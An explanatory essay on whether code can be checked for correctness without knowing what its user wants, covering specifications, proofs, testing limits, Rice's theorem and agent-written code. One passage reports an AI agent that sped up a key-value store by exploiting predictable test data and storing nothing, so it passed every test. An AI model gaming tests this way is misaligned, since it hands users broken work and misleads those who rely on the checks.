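# Can code be checked for correctness without knowing what its user wants?

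## What it means for code to be correct

In computer science, a program is correct with respect to a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check the program against. Compilers, type checkers, tests and mathematical proofs each check a program against something outside it. The people who ask for software usually care instead about whether it does what they wanted it for. Even a one-line function can meet its specification without doing what they wanted, or the reverse.

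Take the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses to show how little a plain sentence settles. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of the 2. Another expects [1, 3, 4], because the 2 had a duplicate and should be gone altogether. Each reading takes one line of Python:

```python
def keep_one(numbers: list[int]) -> list[int]:
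    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def drop_repeated(numbers: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The function `keep_one` stores the numbers as keys in a dictionary, which cannot hold the same key twice, and reads them back in order of first appearance. The function `drop_repeated` keeps only the numbers that occur exactly once in the list.

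Both readings are plausible. The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which took it from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that researchers use to grade code-writing AI. The programmer in their account wanted [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri gives the body of `keep_one` as a language model's typical answer. A function in pandas, a widely used Python library for handling tables, lets the caller choose either behaviour. By default it keeps the first of several equal rows, and with `keep=False` it drops them all. A third setting keeps the last one, which for these five numbers would give [1, 3, 2, 4].

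### Compiling, type checking and testing

A compiler translates the text of a program into instructions that a machine can run, and stops with an error if the text breaks the rules of the language. Python does this automatically whenever it loads a file. Both functions compile as written, though a missing bracket would prevent either from compiling.

A type checker checks, without running a program, whether the program handles the kinds of data it declares. Both functions declare that they take and return a list of integers, and both do. The checker would reject a version that returned a set, but it would accept a function whose whole body is `return numbers`, which returns its input without removing anything.

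A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Suppose a tester chooses [1, 2, 3] and expects [1, 2, 3] back. Both functions pass, and so does `return numbers`. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. In this test the oracle is the expected list, which a person typed in, but it could also be a rule, a second program or a person checking the screen. An implicit oracle, such as the rule that a program must not crash, applies to nearly any program and requires no information about its purpose. Both functions satisfy that rule on any ordinary list of integers.

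Only a list with a repeated number can distinguish the two functions. A tester can find one without asking the user, by running both functions on random lists until their outputs differ. But to write a test, the tester must also specify the expected output for a list such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. It could be [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3, 4] or something else. Python's rules, the types and the wording of the request don't settle which, so the tester has to choose an interpretation of the request.

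### Specification and proof

A test covers one input, but a formal proof covers every input the program might receive, so it needs a general statement instead of a single expected value. The usual form of that statement comes from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a 1969 paper by the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare. Hoare wrote it as P{Q}R, which means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true whenever Q finishes.

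If removing duplicates means keeping one copy of each number, a natural postcondition has two parts: no number appears twice in the result, and a number appears in the result exactly when it appears in the input. Filliâtre's *Removing duplicate elements in an array, using a mutable set* proves that a program meets both conditions. The proof uses Why3, a tool that turns a program and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to automatic provers. The program goes through the array once to count the distinct values, creates a result array of that size, then goes through again and copies each value it has not yet copied. The proof relies on loop invariants, conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every round. One invariant is that, after i elements, the set of values seen so far contains exactly the values among those i elements. Others relate that set to the filled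 part of the result and rule out repeats there. When i reaches the end of the array, the invariants together imply the postcondition. Why3 split the proof into more than twenty small formulas, and the provers verified each in under half a second.

For the reading that drops every repeated number, Lahiri writes the postcondition as two Python assertions, which stop the program with an error if they are false. The first requires everything in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires everything that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. Proving that `drop_repeated` satisfies both is easy, because the function keeps a number exactly when its count is 1. A programmer who doesn't want to write a proof can leave the assertions in the code, and Python will check them on every run. Lahiri notes that tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each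 execution as it happens, and proofs cover all inputs. All three methods require somebody to supply the condition.

Each function is provably correct against its own postcondition but fails the other's. When 2 occurs twice in the input, `keep_one` includes it in the output, which violates the postcondition of `drop_repeated`, while `drop_repeated` leaves it out, which violates that of `keep_one`.

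| Check | `keep_one` | `drop_repeated` | `return numbers` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | pass | pass | pass |
| Has the type list of int to list of int | pass | pass | pass |
| Test: [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] | pass | pass | pass |
| Test: [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4] | pass | fail | fail |
| Test: [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | fail | pass | fail |
| Postcondition: same values as the input, none twice | pass | fail | fail |
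| Postcondition: every value that occurs once, and no others | fail | pass | fail |

The last column shows, however, that a check can depend on only part of what the user wants. A function that removes nothing is wrong on either reading, so a tester who had guessed the wrong reading would still catch it. So would a check that no number appears twice in the result, which both readings require.

Both postconditions also allow more outputs than they seem to. Filliâtre's leaves the order open, so it accepts [4, 3, 2, 1]. Lahiri's fixes neither order nor repeats, and for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] it accepts [4, 1, 3, 3], which contains a duplicate. Endres and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write postconditions for the example. The one that matched what the programmer wanted was only the first of Lahiri's two assertions, which an empty list satisfies. They point out that the extreme case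 is the condition `true`, which holds for any output of any program. A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it, and a proof that a program meets such a specification is valid but tells the user very little.

Hoare's notation also leaves open whether the program finishes. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that when the loop ends, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. He required only that the inputs be nonnegative integers, so y may be 0, and then the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever. The theorem is still true, because it covers only the runs that end. A program is partially correct (Hoare's word was "conditional") if its result is right whenever it finishes. Total correctness also requires that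 the program finish, and Manna and Pnueli (1974), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method to prove the two together. An endless loop is partially correct under both readings of "remove duplicates", because it never returns a wrong list. Both Python functions do finish, because they step through a finite list.

Preconditions also carry a risk, because callers can violate them. Filliâtre's program requires an array with at least one element, because it uses the first element to fill the new array before copying. If a caller passes an empty array, the proof guarantees nothing. This is an example of a model gap, a difference between the conditions someone assumed when checking a program and the conditions in which it runs. Hoare acknowledged a larger gap, because his proofs hold only if the compiler and the hardware behave as the axioms describe.

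### Verification, validation and intent

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as answering the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as answering "Am I building the right product?" Verification compares a program with its specification, while validation compares the specification, or the finished program, with what people wanted. Some industry definitions let validation stop at checking against the written requirements, which leaves open whether those requirements are right.

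The "remove duplicates" example involves an intent, stated requirements and a specification. The intent is what the people a program is for want it to do, whether or not they have written it down, such as return [1, 3, 4]. The stated requirements are the recorded part of that intent, here one short sentence. The specification is the postcondition, which is more definite than that sentence because somebody added the missing information, by asking or by guessing. The difference between the intent and the stated requirements is the requirement gap. Even a flawless proof does not narrow it, because the proof starts from the specification.

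Developers can often guess what a user wants. Lahiri notes that human developers settle such ambiguities through conversation and knowledge of the field. A developer who knows that the integers are customer numbers for a mailing will keep one copy of each and will probably be right. An auditor looking for invoice numbers that occur only once needs a function that drops every repeated number entirely. The context of a request is evidence of intent, but it can mislead, and someone has to ask the user to find out whether it did. Lahiri states the general rule that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

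A check can be wrong in two ways about whether a program does what its user wanted. Suppose the user wanted [1, 3, 4] and received `keep_one`. The test on [1, 2, 3] passes, and so does a proof that the function keeps one copy of everything. Both are false acceptances, because they pass a program that does not do what the user wanted. If the same user does not care about order and receives a program that returns [4, 3, 1], a test that expects exactly [1, 3, 4] fails it. This is a false rejection, because the program does what the user wanted. The tester can fix the test by ignoring order, but it can then pass wrong programs for a user who needs the original order. Whether the test is too strict or too loose depends on what the user wants, which the tester cannot learn by studying the program further.

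Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of ...", and he offered his method for cases where someone can describe those intentions rigorously. This condition is the starting point for the philosophical argument that correctness depends on what someone wants, and it applies equally when an AI model writes the specification.

The question matters more now because AI agents can plan, write and test code from a short request, and the person asking may never read the result. A reader who sees `dict.fromkeys` can realise that the 2 will survive, but how often anyone looks is disputed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents had written for popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61%, and of those with a review,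 59% had been reviewed only by AI. Some of the others may have been reviewed without a record, and in repositories with both kinds of author, human-written changes went unreviewed somewhat more often than agent-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. For 40% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent, who is not independent but does know what the request meant. Human review may still be declining. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code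 those agents wrote. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026), who helps build a coding tool, expects that people will stop reading much code line by line, though a person will still be answerable for what ships. That person will rely on checks, and a reviewing agent given only the words "remove duplicates" can't tell which list the user expects any better than the agent that wrote the code.

So the question is which checks depend on what the user wants, and how much of that anyone can write down.

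## The argument that correctness depends on what someone wants

Hoare's method needs someone who can describe what the user intends. Several philosophers and computer scientists have gone further and argued that nobody can call a program correct or incorrect without relying, sooner or later, on what somebody wanted. Their points fit together into one argument with five premises:

1. A program running on a machine does whatever it does.
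2. To call any of that wrong, someone has to compare it with a standard.
3. The standard comes from a specification.
4. A specification can itself be wrong.
5. What a wrong specification gets wrong is what people wanted.

If all five premises are true, comparing a program only with its specification cannot show that the program is correct in the sense its users care about. The first two are hard to deny. The third and fifth need amending, and critics have also objected to the conclusion.

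### Why a machine's behaviour does not show whether it is malfunctioning

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known defence of the first two premises in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asked what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition, and not some odd function that matches addition on every sum the person has ever done. Kripke argued that pointing to a machine built to compute the right function doesn't settle this, because real machines break down. Suppose a gear slips in an adding machine and 7 + 5 comes out as 13. The machine has behaved just as a machine with a slipping gear does, so 13 counts as a malfunction only relative to the program as its designer intended it. If the designer had wanted to exploit the slipping gear, the machine would be working correctly by the designer's standard.

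The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* mentions an electronic gate that puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for true, the gate computes "and". If low stands for true, it computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Someone has to decide which voltage means true before anyone can say whether the gate gives wrong answers.

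Some philosophers have tried to define a thing's function by what it is physically able to do, without referring to anyone's intentions. A heart's function is to pump blood, for example, because it is able to contract. The entry describes a phone app that is supposed to block call centres and one day starts blocking the owner's friends. On this account, the app has acquired a new function and nothing has gone wrong. The account also gives no way to tell a function from a side effect, such as the phone heating up during a long call.

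William Rapaport, another philosopher, points out that a computer can carry out instructions without reference to anybody's purposes. A machine can add numbers without knowing that it is adding. Peter Suber had argued that without purposes nobody could assess whether a program behaves as intended. Both can be right, because a standard is needed only to judge a program, not to run it.

Source code contains more clues to its purpose than a gear or a voltage does. A reader who finds a function named `remove_duplicates` that returns its input unchanged will suspect a mistake. But the name is useful only as evidence of what its author meant, and it fits both readings of "remove duplicates" equally well. Hatcliff and colleagues (2009), writing about languages for recording the intended behaviour of program parts, observe that "code alone cannot reveal what was intended".

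### Where the standard comes from

Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science and an author of the Stanford entry, wrote in 2011 that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact." For example, a diagram of a payroll system could be a model of an existing program or a specification for a new one. If the diagram and the program don't match, a developer using the diagram as a model corrects the diagram, while a developer using it as a specification corrects the program. The diagram may be identical in both cases, so its authority has to come from the people who use it.

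People can even give this authority to a program. Northeastern University's *Implementations as Formal Specifications* recounts a conversation with one of the writers of Microsoft's compiler for the C# language. He said that for one part of the language, the compiler was the only specification, and whatever it did was correct. A new release of the compiler could therefore make a correct C# program incorrect without any change to the program. The compiler still provides a standard for other people's C# programs, though an unstable one, but there is nothing to check that part of the compiler itself against, so none of its behavior could count as a bug. *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, rejects the practice because code "cannot be its own definition of correctness".

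Software engineers often repeat the remark that a program without a specification cannot be incorrect, only surprising. They usually quote it second hand and credit it to W. D. Young, W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain (1985). Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because most programs have no formal specification and people still call them wrong every day with good reason. In his newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list but returns the largest absolute value. The two are the same for a list of positive numbers, so a test on such a list passes. For [-5, 2], the function returns 5, which isn't in the list. Nobody needs a written specification to see that this is wrong. Wayne attributes this to a specification "in your head", only part of which the test captured.

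Wayne's programmer has an intent in mind rather than a specification. So the third premise should be that the standard comes either from a specification or directly from what somebody wants. This change doesn't weaken the argument, since in the second case correctness already depends on wants.

### How a specification can be wrong

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives an example of a faulty specification for a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Somebody writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The program will always return 1 and C, and the proof is valid because 1 × C = C. The person who wrote the specification meant to exclude 1 but forgot to say so. Adding the condition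 that neither A nor B may be 1 would still allow a program to return -1 and -14, which isn't what anyone wanted. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 would exclude that answer, but then no program could meet the specification for 13, which is prime. Somebody has to decide what the program should do with primes, because the answer doesn't follow from arithmetic.

Smith concluded that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. A failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong, and in practice people adjust both until the two match. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

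*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states the same idea in terms of sets. Let T be the set of all programs in some language, and let U be the subset of T that satisfies the user's intent. A program p is correct if and only if p ∈ U. The set U usually has many members, because there are many ways to do the same thing and users tolerate harmless extras. For example, if someone wants to copy a repository with the tool git, a program that needlessly reinstalls git first may still be acceptable.

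Nobody can test directly whether a program belongs to U, because the user in the case Councilman and colleagues consider can't read the language, and software that can process the language has no direct access to what the user wants. A formal specification s helps because it defines a set ⟦s⟧ of programs that a tool can recognise. If s faithfully expresses a good description, Councilman and colleagues expect ⟦s⟧ to contain all of U and usually more, since descriptions leave things out. For example, the request "create a file at /some/path" does not mention the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. A proof that p ∈ ⟦s⟧ therefore does not show that p ∈ U. Programs in ⟦s⟧ but outside U are false acceptances, like Smith's program that returns 1 and 14. If a careless specification also requires something the user doesn't care about, some members of U fall outside ⟦s⟧, and the check produces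 false rejections.

### Smith's moonrise

Smith's main example concerns a different kind of failure. On 5 October 1960, radar reflections from the risen moon led the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, to report a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because international tension was fairly low, the warning system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

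No one had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would have made no difference. A program's designers first model the part of the world it deals with, then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof compares the program with the specification, and neither includes anything the model leaves out. If the designers had modelled the sky as a place where only missiles return strong signals, even a flawless proof would not have covered the moonrise. Smith expected that there would "always be another moon-rise", because models have to leave things out to be usable. He thought more care could reduce the problem but not remove it.

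Smith wrote during the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile shield. By his figures, the shield would need at least ten million lines of code, while the largest programs proved correct by then had several hundred. Parnas (1985), a software engineer, gave the limits of program verification as one reason he thought the shield's software could not be made reliable.

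The moonrise shows that the fifth premise is incomplete. Everyone involved wanted a warning if and only if missiles were coming, but the designers were wrong about the moon. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake a model gap and distinguish it from a requirement gap. One of their cases contains both. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but the test data were so predictable that it could recreate each value when asked, without saving anything. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever its clients give it, which was a requirement gap. The tests also relied on the assumption that values would be predictable, which was a model gap. Fixing one gap would not have fixed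 the other.

An amended fifth premise would be that a specification is wrong when a program can satisfy it without doing what people wanted in the conditions they actually face. Asking users what they want helps with only part of that problem, since interviewing the generals could not have revealed the fault at Thule.

### The dispute over program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis started the best-known dispute over whether programs can be proved correct with their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result. Proofs about programs, they said, are long and tedious, and hardly anyone would read them, so people can't come to trust them in the same way. They also thought that many real programs change too often, and need specifications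 too complex, for verification to be worthwhile.

Defenders of proof answered that a computer can read the proofs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made that case by 1962 and returned to it in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985). A program is a mathematical object, he wrote, and debugging it by trying examples is like verifying a theorem by substituting numbers. Being checkable by a computer is part of what makes something a proof. The checking program may have bugs of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arkoudas and Bringsjord replied in 2007 that a proof checker can be fairly small, which makes it easier to verify.

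In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof is about an abstract program, while people rely on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee that a machine will work. The article provoked a long and angry correspondence. Clemm (1990) complained in an online discussion that Fetzer had only stated the obvious, that a proof is relative to axioms about the hardware. Hoare had made the same point in 1969.

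The critics were right that a proof is only as good as its assumptions and its checker, but their doubts about using proof in practice now seem less justified. Krentsel and colleagues cite proofs of real systems such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and automatic provers checked.

The dispute settles almost nothing about intent. Even with a perfect checker and hardware that never failed, Smith's factoring program would still return 1 and 14. One reader came closer to the issue in a letter to the editor supporting De Millo and colleagues. The letter divided software errors into bugs in the implementation and errors in the specification. The reader also could not recall a single occasion, in ten years of work on statistical and econometric software, when a proof would have been useful.

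### Is correctness only conformity to a specification?

Many computer scientists could accept all of this and deny that it has anything to do with correctness. On their view, correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, and whether the specification suits anybody is a separate matter. Meyer and Weber (2025) define this relation without mentioning users, in a theory of programming built from elementary set theory. Programs and specifications are objects of the same kind in their theory, and the ordinary subset relation is enough to define correctness. Roughly, a specification is a set of permitted pairs of input and result, and a program is correct if every pair it can produce is in the set.

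This way of speaking is useful because two engineers who disagree about what a customer wants can still agree on whether the program meets a particular specification. A supplier can also show that it has delivered what the contract describes, even if the customer now regrets the contract.

Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to use the word like this, because a program "proven correct" may still not do what people intend. This is largely a disagreement about vocabulary, and either usage is harmless if people keep to it. But under the narrow definition, whether the program does what its user wants is still an open question, with another name such as validation or reliability. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, says software fails when its behaviour departs from the user's requirements, so reliability covers speed and ease of use as well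 as right answers. Reliability also depends on who is using the program. In his example, a text editor has a 0.97 chance of running for eight hours without failure for a secretary, but only 0.83 for a hacker, who presumably puts it to harder use.

Adobe's *Program Correctness* (2025), a conference talk, takes a position between the two. It calls it nonsensical to claim that a solution is correct when it "does not meet agreed-upon requirements". This ties correctness to requirements, as Meyer and Weber would, but only to those that people have agreed on. Meeting a requirement is not enough if the customer never agreed to it, or agreed to wording that the supplier read differently.

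### Faults that are wrong for everyone

A crash looks like a counterexample to the whole argument, because nobody asks a user whether their program should crash.

Even so, some people want behaviour that most would call a fault. The Adobe talk describes a program named `add_one`, which reads a file of whole numbers and writes out each one increased by 1. Programs usually store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, so there is a largest possible value. Adding 1 to that value causes an overflow, after which C++ no longer defines what the program will do. By almost any general standard that is a bug. In the talk's example, however, the input never contains numbers near the limit, the program runs on a specialised processor and its users always want more speed. A check for overflow might slow the program down and would never catch anything. The talk uses this case to raise the question of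 whether it is sometimes better to write incorrect code.

Crashes can be deliberate. The Python assertions in the duplicates example stop the program with an error, because a programmer may prefer no list to a wrong one. Someone writing flight-control software would probably prefer that it keep running, even with a wrong result.

Smith uses a refrigerator contract to show how much people agree on without saying so. A buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, at most 200 watts of power, a manufacturing cost under $100 and half a cubic metre of space. Nobody would add that the refrigerator must not weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles when the door opens, yet every buyer relies on both. Buyers and manufacturers also assume exceptions that the contract doesn't state. If a customer unplugs the refrigerator or runs a toaster inside it, the temperature will leave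 the permitted range, but the manufacturer will not be at fault.

A rule against crashing works as an implicit oracle because nearly everybody wants programs not to crash, and a tester can rely on that. Correctness still depends on what people want in such cases, but the tester does not always have to consult the particular user, and checks for crashes find real faults without doing so.

### Whose intent counts

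Smith doubted that "what people wanted" is a single thing. Suppose, he wrote, that the people want peace, and the President thinks this means a strong defence. The Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar. The computer companies then have to recognise six kinds of radar pattern, and the engineers must build amplifiers with certain characteristics. Finally, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on one wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without helping to bring peace. Smith asked whether the intent that matters is the technician's or what people twenty years later would say somebody should have intended.

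The second possibility goes beyond the fifth premise. People can want things that are bad for them, and a program that gives them those things does what they intended. Some would still call it wrong because it doesn't do what its users needed. The argument shows that judgements of correctness depend at least on what somebody wants, but not that they depend only on that.

Buda and Primiero (2024), whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argue that designers, developers, policy makers and sellers all help to set the criteria of correctness, along with end users. Privacy and copyright laws also restrict what a developer may build, whatever the customer asks for. For example, a program might copy private medical records exactly as its user wanted. Whether to call it correct but illegal, or simply incorrect, is partly a choice of words, but the user's satisfaction does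 not make it acceptable in either case.

Code can sometimes be checked against a published standard without asking users what they want. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a case from FrodoKEM, a method for setting up secret keys between computers. The standard specifies how many bits of a message go into each coefficient, but one routine always packed two, which is right for the smallest of the method's parameter sets and wrong for the larger ones. The provers had confirmed that no run-time errors could occur, and the program passed the test vectors for the smallest set. Tests with known answers for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

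Lahiri's rule that only the user can say whether a specification is correct is therefore too strong as a guide to practice. The user, or someone acting for them, must still decide to implement FrodoKEM, but a checker can then consult the standard instead of asking the user about each detail. The standard also gets its authority from people, who adopted it so that their computers could work together and who could revise it if it proved faulty. The objection refutes the claim that correctness depends on the user alone, but not the broader claim that it depends on what some people want or have laid down.

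Stakeholders can also disagree about what a program should do. Krentsel and colleagues define stakeholders as the people authorised to judge a program's behaviour and settle trade-offs. They may be the program's users or people who represent those users. For example, a networking team and a billing team may understand the instruction "prioritize VIP traffic" differently. Until someone with authority chooses one interpretation, the same program can be correct for one team and incorrect for the other.

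### When nobody has decided what they want

People often ask for a program before they have decided exactly what it should do. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Wayne considers someone who asks an AI model for a program involving a unit conversion. The person does not specify whether the result should appear in a text box or a pop-up, or whether the conversion factor should be 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne argues that if the person is happy with whatever the model makes, the request was precise enough. A critic could conclude that there was never any fact about which program was correct.

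For some details, that is right. If the factor converts miles to kilometres and the person has no view about decimals, neither 16 nor 16.09 is wrong for 10 miles. But 160 is wrong, and the person would say so at once. An incomplete intent leaves some results open and still excludes others. In the notation of Councilman and colleagues, some programs clearly belong to U, some clearly don't, and the user hasn't decided about the rest.

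Correctness is harder to judge when people discover a requirement only after something has gone wrong. Marginalia's *meditation on software correctness*, a blog post, imagines a function that factors integers by quietly contacting an online service. The stated requirements don't forbid this, but when the network goes down and the function fails, its users may well call it a bug. The post argues that with most bugs, the code surprises people and they quickly invent a requirement that it has broken.

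"Invent" fits some of these cases better than others. Krentsel and colleagues remark that few people would think to state that a key-value store must store the values it receives. Anyone asked beforehand would have agreed that it must, so people already wanted this and the fast program was wrong from the start. Krentsel and colleagues also describe a person who realises that refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure sum. That person may have had no view until then. If so, the agent did not violate anything its user wanted at the time, and became unacceptable when the user decided that refunds needed approval. Krentsel and colleagues allow that a program can satisfy its stakeholders when they accept it and later stop doing so because their intent has changed.

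A claim that a program is correct must therefore specify whose wants it refers to, and at what time. If those people have not yet decided what they want, there is no fact about the program's correctness for a test to find.

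## What theory says a check can settle

Even if a specification captures exactly what people want from a program, a check may fail to settle whether the program meets it, because there can be too many inputs to try and no single method can analyse every program. Theorists can prove these limits. Other limits exist because the specification may be wrong, or its author may have been mistaken about the world in which the program runs, and theorists support these mostly with arguments rather than proofs.

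### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral thesis, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does when it runs. "Returns the list with one copy of each number" is a semantic property, while "contains the word `if`" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. To decide a property, an algorithm must stop with the right answer, yes or no, for every program.

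The proof shows that such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it behaves like `keep_one`, the function that keeps one copy of each number. To learn whether some program `a` finishes on an input `i`, they could write:

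```python
def t(numbers):
    a(i)
    return keep_one(numbers)
```

If `a(i)` finishes, `t` ignores its result and behaves exactly like `keep_one`. If `a(i)` runs forever, `t` never returns. We could therefore use the checker on `t` to find out whether `a(i)` finishes. No algorithm can determine that for every `a` and `i`, so the checker cannot exist.

Asking only for partial correctness, which tolerates endless loops, doesn't avoid the halting problem. A checker for it would accept `t` whether or not `a(i)` finishes. But if the last line is changed to `return numbers`, the function gives wrong answers if `a(i)` finishes, so it is partially correct only if `a(i)` runs forever, and a checker for partial correctness would solve the halting problem too.

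The theorem concerns a single method that has to work for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as Filliâtre did for his duplicate remover. Automatic tools are also possible if they can sometimes return no verdict, reject some correct programs or accept some incorrect ones. A tool may instead require the programmer to supply a proof, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. And if a program uses only a fixed amount of memory, a tool can in principle check every state the program could reach.

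*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes that students who have just proved Rice's theorem look for products whose advertised claims would require deciding a semantic property of arbitrary programs. One of its examples is automated code review, whose guarantees, it argues, "can never be total". That is true of a service that promises the right verdict on any code. A service that accepts only code with a machine-checked proof can give a complete guarantee for what it accepts, but it will reject correct programs submitted without one.

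Rice's theorem also assumes that the property to check is already given. Even if the theorem didn't limit what a checker could decide, someone would still have to specify whether it should check for the behaviour of `keep_one` or of `drop_repeated`.

### How far testing can go

An 8-bit number is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an adder for two 8-bit numbers has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A tester can try them all. Adding one bit to each input doubles the range of both and so quadruples the number of pairs.

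| Size of each input | Pairs of inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 2^16 = 65,536 | 66 millionths of a second |
| 16 bits | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 32 bits | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 64 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^22 years |

A thousand machines could test every input to the 32-bit adder in seven months. For the 64-bit adder, one machine would need about 780 billion times the age of the universe. A list has no maximum length, so `keep_one` has infinitely many inputs and no machine could test them all, however fast.

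Trying every pair of inputs is as conclusive as a proof if the output depends only on those two inputs. A program that also keeps a hidden count of its calls could pass all 65,536 tests and fail on the next call.

Testers who can't try everything usually take a sample. If a billion randomly chosen pairs all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the adder fails on no more than about three pairs in a billion. With 2^128 possible pairs, that still allows up to about 10^30 wrong answers. The estimate is useful only if the numbers people add are similarly random, and real users add small numbers far more often than they would appear in a random sample.

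This arithmetic applies only if the tester can recognise a right answer. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if deciding whether its output is right would take extraordinary effort. Many programs are like this because people write them to find out something they don't know. For example, the specification "count the primes below this 40-digit number" is clear, but a tester who already knew the count would not need the program.

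A tester can still partly check the program by running it on small inputs with known answers, such as the 4 primes below 10 or the 25 below 100. The tester can also reject any answer larger than the 40-digit number itself without knowing the right one. Another option is to compare the program's output with that of a second, independently written program, which Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. If the outputs differ, at least one program has a fault, but matching outputs may come from a shared mistake.

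### What a proof adds

Someone could prove that a program counts primes correctly without knowing how many there are below any particular number.

Hoare's division program shows how a few lines of reasoning can cover infinitely many inputs. In Python it looks like this:

```python
r, q = x, 0
while y <= r:
    r, q = r - y, q + 1
```

For nonnegative integers x and y, the postcondition to prove is that x = r + y × q and r < y. The proof is difficult because the loop may run any number of times. Under Hoare's rule for loops, an invariant, which every round preserves, still holds when the loop ends and its test is false. In symbols, if P ∧ B {S} P, then P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P, where P is the invariant, B is the loop's test and S is one round.

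Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass through the loop replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, and (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q, so the invariant still holds. The test y ≤ r ensures that r never becomes negative. When the loop ends, the test is false, so r < y. This completes the proof for every x and y on which the program finishes.

If x and y are 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 pairs to test, as with the adder. Even one test can take too long, since dividing the largest 64-bit number by 1 takes about 1.8 × 10^19 subtractions, or 585 years at a billion per second. The proof establishes the result without running the program, but it does not cover the running time, which most users would object to. Hoare called this postcondition necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

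### What types guarantee

Type checkers work within the limits of Rice's theorem by rejecting some programs that would have run without trouble. In return, a well-designed checker can guarantee a property of every program it accepts. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved such a guarantee for a small language that modeled the programming language ML. He summed it up by saying that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Computer scientists now call a type system with such a guarantee sound.

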